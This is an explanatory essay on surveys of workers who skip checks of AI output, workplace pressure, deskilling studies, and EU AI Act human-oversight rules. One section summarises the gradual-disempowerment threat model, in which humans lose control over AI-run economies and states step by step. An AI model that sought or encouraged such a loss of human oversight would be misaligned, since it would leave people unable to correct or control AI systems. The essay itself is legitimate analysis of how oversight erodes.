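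The answers vary widely by country. In country summaries from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 78% of employees in China said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, compared with 51% in New Zealand.

The survey asked about mistakes due to AI, without specifying whether workers had checked the output. A later KPMG guide nevertheless attributes Australian workers' mistakes to "relying on AI output without sufficient verification". According to Melbourne Business School, 59% of Australian employees had made mistakes due to AI and 57% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, so at least 2% must have made a mistake despite saying that they always evaluated what they used.

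### How the question changes the answer

Resume Now, a company that offers an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025. It reports that 35% "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it. This figure appears to combine the 18% who usually trusted the output as it was and the 17% who reviewed it only when something seemed off. Another 25% reviewed it most of the time, and 40% reviewed it every time.

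It is unclear how many of these people were describing how they used AI at work. Only 40% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work, and Resume Now doesn't say whether the rest also answered the question about reviewing. If they did, many may have been thinking of AI they used at home, or guessing what they would do.

GoTo, which sells communications and IT software, reports in *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) that 55% of employees surveyed did not consistently review AI output for high-stakes work, such as financial analyses and material for clients. For low-stakes work, such as emails and notes, 69% did not always double-check it. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and covered 1,250 full-time knowledge workers and 1,250 people who make IT decisions, according to Workplace Intelligence's *Pulse of Work in 2026 Study* (2026).

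The results differ partly because each question draws the line in a different place:

| Survey | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Has ever relied on unevaluated output at work | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Has done so sometimes or more often | 42% |
| Resume Now | Reviews output rarely or only occasionally | 35% |
| GoTo | Does not consistently review output for high-stakes work | 55% |
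| GoTo | Has used output despite suspecting poor quality or errors | 43% |

An analyst who checks 19 of her 20 client reports would count towards GoTo's 55% but not Resume Now's 35%. The 43% in the last row had noticed a possible problem and used the output anyway, so reminding them to read more carefully might not help.

*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of workers put human judgment first, a finding that *No AI takeover* (Human Resources Director, 2026) links to Resume Now. Two months later, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them. Both findings could be true, because a worker can begin with her own view of a company, ask AI for a report that supports it, and never check the figures. "Reviewing" can also mean only reading a draft through, while "verifying" suggests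 comparing it with a source.

### Bosses, colleagues and the job market

In GoTo's survey, 60% of employees felt pressured to use AI to boost their productivity. The figure does not show who applied the pressure, so it is not quite a measure of peer pressure. Nearly half (47%) said their performance reviews took AI use into account, which suggests the pressure came from employers.

The Melbourne question is just as broad. Gillespie and colleagues found that 48% of employees were concerned about being left behind if they did not use AI at work. The analyst might agree because her teammates deliver sooner, because her manager praises AI users, or because job advertisements list AI skills. KPMG's Samantha Gloede told Euronews (2025) that people felt they would fall behind "their competitors", but the question included nothing about competitors.

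SHRM, a US association for human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026. Leadership (38%) and direct managers (36%) were key sources of pressure to use AI, and 37% of workers said the pressure came from within themselves. SHRM's discussion of these figures does not mention colleagues, but they could still contribute to the pressure from within, since someone who compares herself with a faster teammate may feel that she is pushing herself.

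Pressure to use AI and pressure to produce more also seem to affect different people. Entry-level and early-career workers felt the most pressure to use AI (45% reported it). But 35% of individual contributors, who do not manage anyone, said AI had raised performance expectations, compared with 70% of directors and more senior staff. Half of individual contributors said the pace of work had stayed the same. Junior workers may therefore have to show that they use AI but not have to work faster, which would leave them time to check its output.

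GoTo's results give more direct evidence that colleagues add to one another's workload. Of the employees surveyed, 59% were responsible for reviewing AI-generated content from co-workers or people who reported to them. Among those reviewers, 77% said it took longer to review than human work, and 79% said they regularly received poor or faulty output. The growing burden on code reviewers may therefore extend to other office jobs. These are reviewers' impressions, though, and GoTo did not time the reviews.

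In the same survey, 31% of workers also described an unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its mistakes, and 14% had been told to stay quiet after reporting an AI error. If the analyst's team treats complaints about AI as disloyal, she may see little point in looking for errors.

### Why two percentages cannot show a link

It is tempting to put the figures side by side and conclude that pressure causes unchecked work. Suppose that 50 of 100 workers feel pressured and 60 of the 100 do not check AI output. The same totals can come from very different workplaces:

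| | No link: don't check | No link: check | Strong link: don't check | Strong link: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Not pressured | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| All workers | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the workplace with no link, 60% of workers skip the check whether they feel pressured or not. In the other, 90% of pressured workers skip it, compared with 30% of the rest. A survey that published only the totals would report for both workplaces that 50% of workers feel pressured and 60% skip the check. The same totals would also fit a workplace where pressured workers are more careful, with 40% of them skipping the check compared with 80% of the rest.

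GoTo's figures have the same problem. 60% of employees feel pressured and 55% don't consistently review high-stakes output, but the share who do both could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. It would be 33% if the two were unrelated.

GoTo's results by age suggest a possible link between pressure and unchecked work. Among Gen Z employees, 76% felt pressured to use AI, and 57% had used output they suspected was poor or faulty, both well above the averages for all employees. But Gen Z employees were also more likely to trust AI over their own judgment (38%, against 28% overall), which could explain why they used such output even without pressure. Those who felt pressured may also have been no more likely to use it than those who didn't.

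One GoTo question combines the two ideas, and 42% of employees considered a possible AI error less worrying than coming across as "slow" or "replaceable". Some may have worried about looking slow to their teammates, and others about being laid off. They were also stating a preference, not reporting what they had done. Fear can discourage AI use too, as 31% had hesitated to use AI because they might be blamed for its mistakes.

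Gillespie and colleagues report that employees who felt more strain at work also reported more complacent use of AI (*r* = 0.31). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average strain would also be above average in complacent use, compared with 40% of people with below-average strain. But strain can come from many things besides pressure from coworkers, and complacent use includes more than skipping checks.

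In the same survey, employees who reported more harm from AI at work, such as more workload, stress and pressure, engaged slightly more critically with AI. This does not fit neatly with the idea that strain makes people careless, but the link was very weak. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of critical engagement, perceived harm had a standardised coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.41 for AI literacy and −0.24 for trust in AI.

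Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* suggests only that pressure to use AI "may" make unchecked use worse. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes because they questioned each person only once. Even a strong link wouldn't show that pressure causes unchecked use, since a manager's tight deadline could both make people feel pressured and leave them no time to check. People who skip checks could also feel pressured because they spend so long fixing mistakes that they fall behind.

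### Hidden checks and invented AI use

All these figures depend on what people are willing to admit. Gillespie and colleagues made their survey anonymous, but still warn that employees may have understated careless use to make a good impression. People can also misremember, as some pilots did in the cockpit experiments.

In the Melbourne survey, 63% of employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, while 47% admitted to using it in ways that could be considered inappropriate. Some of the gap may come from people hiding their own behaviour. But if one person in a team of ten misuses AI, the other nine can all report having seen or heard of it, so the gap doesn't show how many people lied.

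Differences in honesty can also create a link where none exists. Suppose that, among the 100 workers from the example with no link, half of the people in each cell never admit to anything embarrassing, so they deny feeling pressured and claim to check. The survey would record 25 pressured workers, of whom 15 (60%) skip the check, and 75 workers without pressure, of whom 15 (20%) skip it. Researchers would find a strong link because the same people were honest about both pressure and checking.

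Workers have reasons to hide their AI use, such as the risk of losing their supervisors' trust, as happened in the experiments described earlier. In Resume Now's survey, 15% of respondents had used AI at work without telling their manager. That is more than a third of the 40% who had used it for work.

Fewer workers may be hiding their use of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, describes a survey of 2,037 working US adults for WalkMe, which sells AI software to businesses. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. People may have become more open, or they may be behaving as before but no longer think of sending an AI-written email as passing it off as their own.

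Others claim to use AI more than they do. The Hungarian article *Workers Pretend to Use AI to Impress Their Boss* (PCWPlus, 2026) reports that 48% of 1,000 full-time US employees admitted exaggerating their AI use or skill to meet their bosses' expectations, in a survey involving the analytics company Visier. *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* (Hale, 2026) attributes such lies to fear, and *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) specifically to fear of losing a job.

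These explanations concern bosses and the job market, but exaggerating AI use could also put pressure on colleagues. Suppose the analyst's teammate works late to finish a report by hand, then tells everyone that AI wrote it in an hour. The analyst may conclude that she is using the tool badly and try to match a pace that AI didn't make possible. A survey would record her teammate as a heavy AI user, and his answer about how often he checks its output would mean very little.

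### A better question for whole teams

Asking about one recent piece of work would avoid several of these problems. Researchers could ask: "Think of the last AI output you passed on at work. What did you check first, and if you checked less than you wanted to, what was the main reason?" Possible reasons would include a manager's deadline, faster colleagues, a teammate waiting for the work, fear of losing a job, and trust in the tool. This would be easier to answer accurately than a question about what people usually do, and a single lapse from last year would no longer count.

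The answers would be most useful if everyone in a team gave them weekly for several months. Researchers could then see whether the analyst checked less than usual in the weeks after her teammates sped up. They would also need to record deadlines and changes to the AI tool, since either could affect the whole team at once.

Researchers could ask a worker how many of her teammates had checked their last AI output, then compare her guess with their own reports. If workers overestimated how many colleagues skipped the check, researchers could tell some teams the real figure and see whether their members then checked more.

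Weekly questions might remind people to check, so some teams should answer only at the beginning and end of the study. Where the work allows it, researchers could compare the answers with records of which source files people opened. That would expose some cases where people reported checks they never made, but it wouldn't show whether real checks were careless.

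## Could skipped checks add up to a loss of human oversight?

The last step in the claim requires a loss of oversight that people could not easily reverse when they wanted to. One skipped check doesn't amount to that, because a worker who sends out an unread AI draft on Friday can still read the next one on Monday.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over society without any single decision to give it up. The paper observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, but that may matter less than the systems' dependence on human work and thought.

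AI could remove that dependence step by step. Suppose ten lenders each have a person approve every loan. One lets AI approve small loans, answers customers in minutes, and wins business from the others, so they do the same. Then one of them extends the policy to larger loans. After a few rounds, people no longer approve any loans, although each lender was only responding to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they cannot compete. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, which makes it harder to keep people involved.

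Companies that profit from AI could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that relied on taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and even human extinction, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any AI that seeks power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This objection matters less for checks at work, because people can stop checking the AI they already have. If progress stalled, losing the skill to check might even do more harm, since the AI would keep making mistakes that fewer people could find.

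### The same pattern among colleagues

Pressure among colleagues could work like competition between lenders on a smaller scale. An analyst who keeps checking her sources falls behind teammates who don't, and the whole team can stop checking without anyone proposing it. Kulveit and colleagues do not make this connection in the body of their paper, which mainly covers competition between firms and between states. They come closest when they suggest that people who avoid AI may find it harder to take part in a culture that depends on it.

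The comparison has limits, because a team can escape competitive pressure more easily than an industry can, unless its manager is under pressure from faster firms. The analyst's manager can give everyone an extra day and insist on the source check. A lender that loses its customers goes out of business, even if its owners value oversight. Rival firms have no shared manager, so they need a law or an agreement to slow down together and keep their checks.

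Skipped checks could also make a wider loss of human influence harder to see. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that loss partly by the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. If a manager signs an AI recommendation without reading it, company records will show a human decision.

### From one team to a lasting loss

Getting from one team's skipped checks to a lasting loss of oversight takes four further premises:

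1. Checking declines across many workplaces.
2. People lose the skill to check, or firms lose the staff to do it.
3. The resulting errors go unnoticed.
4. Restoring the checks is costly.

Each premise rules out one way to prevent a loss of human oversight. For example, if checking declined everywhere but clients noticed every error, firms would soon have a reason to check again.

Evidence of a widespread decline in checking is mixed. Human review became less common at the software company that He and colleagues followed, while open-source projects came to review agents' code about as often as human code. In surveys, many workers admit to skipping some checks, but few say they never check. These results fit a patchy decline better than a general collapse. But many workplaces use the same few AI tools, so a change in those tools that made checking seem unnecessary could affect all of those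 workplaces at once.

### Skills that people never learn

Someone who relies on AI may fail to learn a skill or lose one she already had. Researchers have better evidence for the first.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them, and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

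The quiz tested skills people need to oversee AI, such as reading code and working out why it fails. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. But how people used AI seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from the screen recordings. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may also have been better learners.

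Liu, Christian and colleagues tested a shorter exposure in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Participants worked through fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then tried three more after the researchers removed the AI without warning. In one experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the other group solved 74%. The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

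Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, but again, people chose how to use it. Participants reached the final problems only minutes after they lost access to the AI, and their pay did not depend on correct answers, so the result may reflect a brief drop in effort more than a lasting loss of ability.

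AI can also help people learn. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later, but participants who had used the assistant to generate text lost theirs. Fan also describes a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. In a later exam, students who had used an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 17% lower than a group without AI. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.

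Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim about the whole population in either direction. The experiments are small and mostly involve learners, while the large datasets on AI use don't show what people can do without it. But the results do point to a specific risk in skipping checks, because delegating a task without reviewing the output is the use of AI that these studies most often link to poor learning.

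### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most discussed evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

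*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections to this before-and-after comparison of 19 doctors. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

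A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
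|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before, but the study could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the earlier study. AI also didn't improve their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. Together, the two studies don't settle whether experts lose skill from using AI.

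Experts' impressions of their own skill would not show whether they are losing the ability to check AI's work. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and interprets changes in their confidence as erosion of their ability to verify AI answers. But confidence can also fall because people have learned how convincing a wrong answer can be.

### Reviewers who no longer understand the work

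Checking also depends on knowing the particular code or company. Suppose a programmer approves 50 AI-written changes after a glance. She may still be an excellent programmer, but when the 51st change depends on the first 50, she doesn't know the code well enough to judge it.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues call this gap "comprehension debt". In their theory of code review, shallow review increases the debt, which makes the next review harder to do well. Reviewers also get less practice at finding faults, and people who spend less time writing code may lose some of the knowledge they need to review it. Junior staff learn less too, because senior colleagues give them fewer useful comments, and one practitioner asked how people can review what they "do not yet know how to build".

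These propositions rest on practitioners' accounts, and nobody has yet tested the theory as a whole. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, so it isn't clear that reviewers got less practice. But many more changes went through without human review, leaving much more code that perhaps only its author understood, or possibly nobody did.

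A firm can also run short of reviewers by hiring too few junior workers. Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI have hired fewer of them. If it takes five years to train a good reviewer, a firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice the shortage until its senior staff leave, and replacing them will then take years.

### Errors that nobody notices

A firm may not notice that its staff have lost the ability to check. Suppose AI gets 10 of every 100 reports wrong and analysts catch 8 of them, so 2 bad reports reach clients. The AI then improves until only 2 in 100 are wrong, and the analysts stop checking. Clients still receive 2 bad reports, and the firm sees no change. If a later update restores the old error rate, clients will receive all 10 bad reports.

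*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the easiest kind of damage to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But an employer will notice the loss only if it tests people without AI. If it looks only at finished work, a better AI tool can hide the decline in its staff's skills.

Errors that cause prompt and obvious harm are less likely to pile up. If faulty code charges a shop's customers twice, the shop will soon hear about it. But a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may never learn why. Skipped checks are most likely to become a lasting problem in work where people outside the firm can't easily catch the mistakes its staff miss.

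### The cost of starting again

A short period of pressure could have lasting effects if people lose skill during it. In the earlier example based on Huang and colleagues' model, a worker whose skill at finding errors was 0.25 stopped checking when her colleagues sped up. Once the pace returned to normal, checking would be worth her effort only if her skill was above about 0.18. She would start again if it was still 0.25, but if it had fallen to 0.15, she would keep passing on unread work.

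Huang and colleagues do not model the loss of skill, so this only illustrates how it could happen. *AI as Teammate* describes restoring the lost practice as the most straightforward fix in principle. But in the model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), keeping a worker involved when she performs worse than the AI reduces output now, though it builds her skill for later.

Doing some work by hand may add little time in some jobs. Each of the analyst's reports takes four days by hand, or three with an AI draft and a full source check. If she wrote one report in ten by hand, ten reports would take 31 days instead of 30, about 3% longer. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep her skills up. The source checks add more time, since teammates who skip them finish ten reports in 20 days.

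### Can people keep control with fewer checks?

Some loss of line-by-line checking may not matter if people check something more important instead. A manager doesn't redo every calculation in the department, and programmers could likewise define what a program should do and test whether it does. One practitioner in Agarwal and Miller's collection compares this to tasting a dish without reviewing the recipe. It works well when faults show up in the result, as when a test purchase reveals that a program charges the wrong tax. But a hidden security flaw or a plausible but false revenue figure can go unnoticed however many test purchases or readings people do. Practitioners also warn that people who review only goals and overall design can lose their understanding of the details, even if they pay close attention. So people can move their checks to a higher level, but some of them still need to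 know the work well enough to investigate when a result looks wrong.

Automated review can also safely replace some human work, with strong evidence from breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two people read each set of images, or screening with AI support. AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it).

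This shows that less human checking doesn't have to mean worse results. But the researchers had a clear way to count missed cancers, and they compared the whole arrangement with the old one before declaring it safe. Few offices do anything similar when they let one AI review another's work, and two AI systems can miss the same errors. Practitioners disagree about whether automated code review improves quality. Even if it does, people may understand less of what they are responsible for. The Swedish trial measured only results, and good results don't show that people could step in if results turned bad.

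Employers could reverse a decline in checking, because they decide how much time and staff to devote to it. They also lose money when mistakes drive clients away, so there is good reason to doubt that one team's bad habits will last. However, clients and the public bear some of the losses, so employers may restore fewer checks than everyone affected would want. An employer that has lost its skilled reviewers can't replace them by issuing a policy, and one that checks while its rivals do not may lose business before it benefits from checking. There is no known documented case of an employer letting checks on AI work lapse and later restoring them, so it is hard to say how long this takes.

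Checking norms can also recover. The open-source projects began reviewing most agent-written code within months, and some of the students that Cassee and colleagues studied took back decisions they had handed to AI. In Biswas's simplified model, a team that has stopped checking can get stuck that way, but this doesn't happen in the full simulation. A team that adopts a new norm may quickly start opening its sources again, but whether its members can still spot a false figure depends on what they learned or kept practising in the meantime. Recovery is therefore most likely soon after checking declines, while the people who know how to check are still there.

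### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14(1), reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must also enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, detect unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

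These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The regulation also softens a separate duty on staff training. According to its introductory text, employers that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

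Much office work will fall outside Article 14. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border management among the high-risk uses. A recruiter who uses AI to rank job applicants would probably be covered, but an analyst who uses it to draft company reports probably would not be, and neither would most programmers.

Suppose the recruiter's employer requires her to click "approved" under each AI ranking, and she clicks it without opening any applications. Her click alone is unlikely to satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight that can be effective, because it doesn't show that she understood the system or could have detected a fault. SAIG, a site about the Act, says that organisations using high-risk systems must also assign competent, trained people to oversee them. An employer that gave her no training, or only ten seconds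 per applicant, would have trouble arguing that it had done so.

But Article 14 mainly covers what a system must make possible, and it does not generally require a person to check every output. A provider could supply clear explanations, warnings about automation bias and a working override button, and the recruiter could ignore them all. The article does require a check when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The lack of a similar rule for other high-risk systems suggests that the article does not by itself require a separate check of each ranking.

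Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Kulveit and colleagues support laws that require such oversight but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a company could gain by handing decisions to AI, the more reason it has to get around the rules. A quick click on "approved" would be an easy way to do that. Regulators would learn more from a test like the one Yin and colleagues propose, in which the employer plants known errors among the rankings and records how many the recruiter catches.
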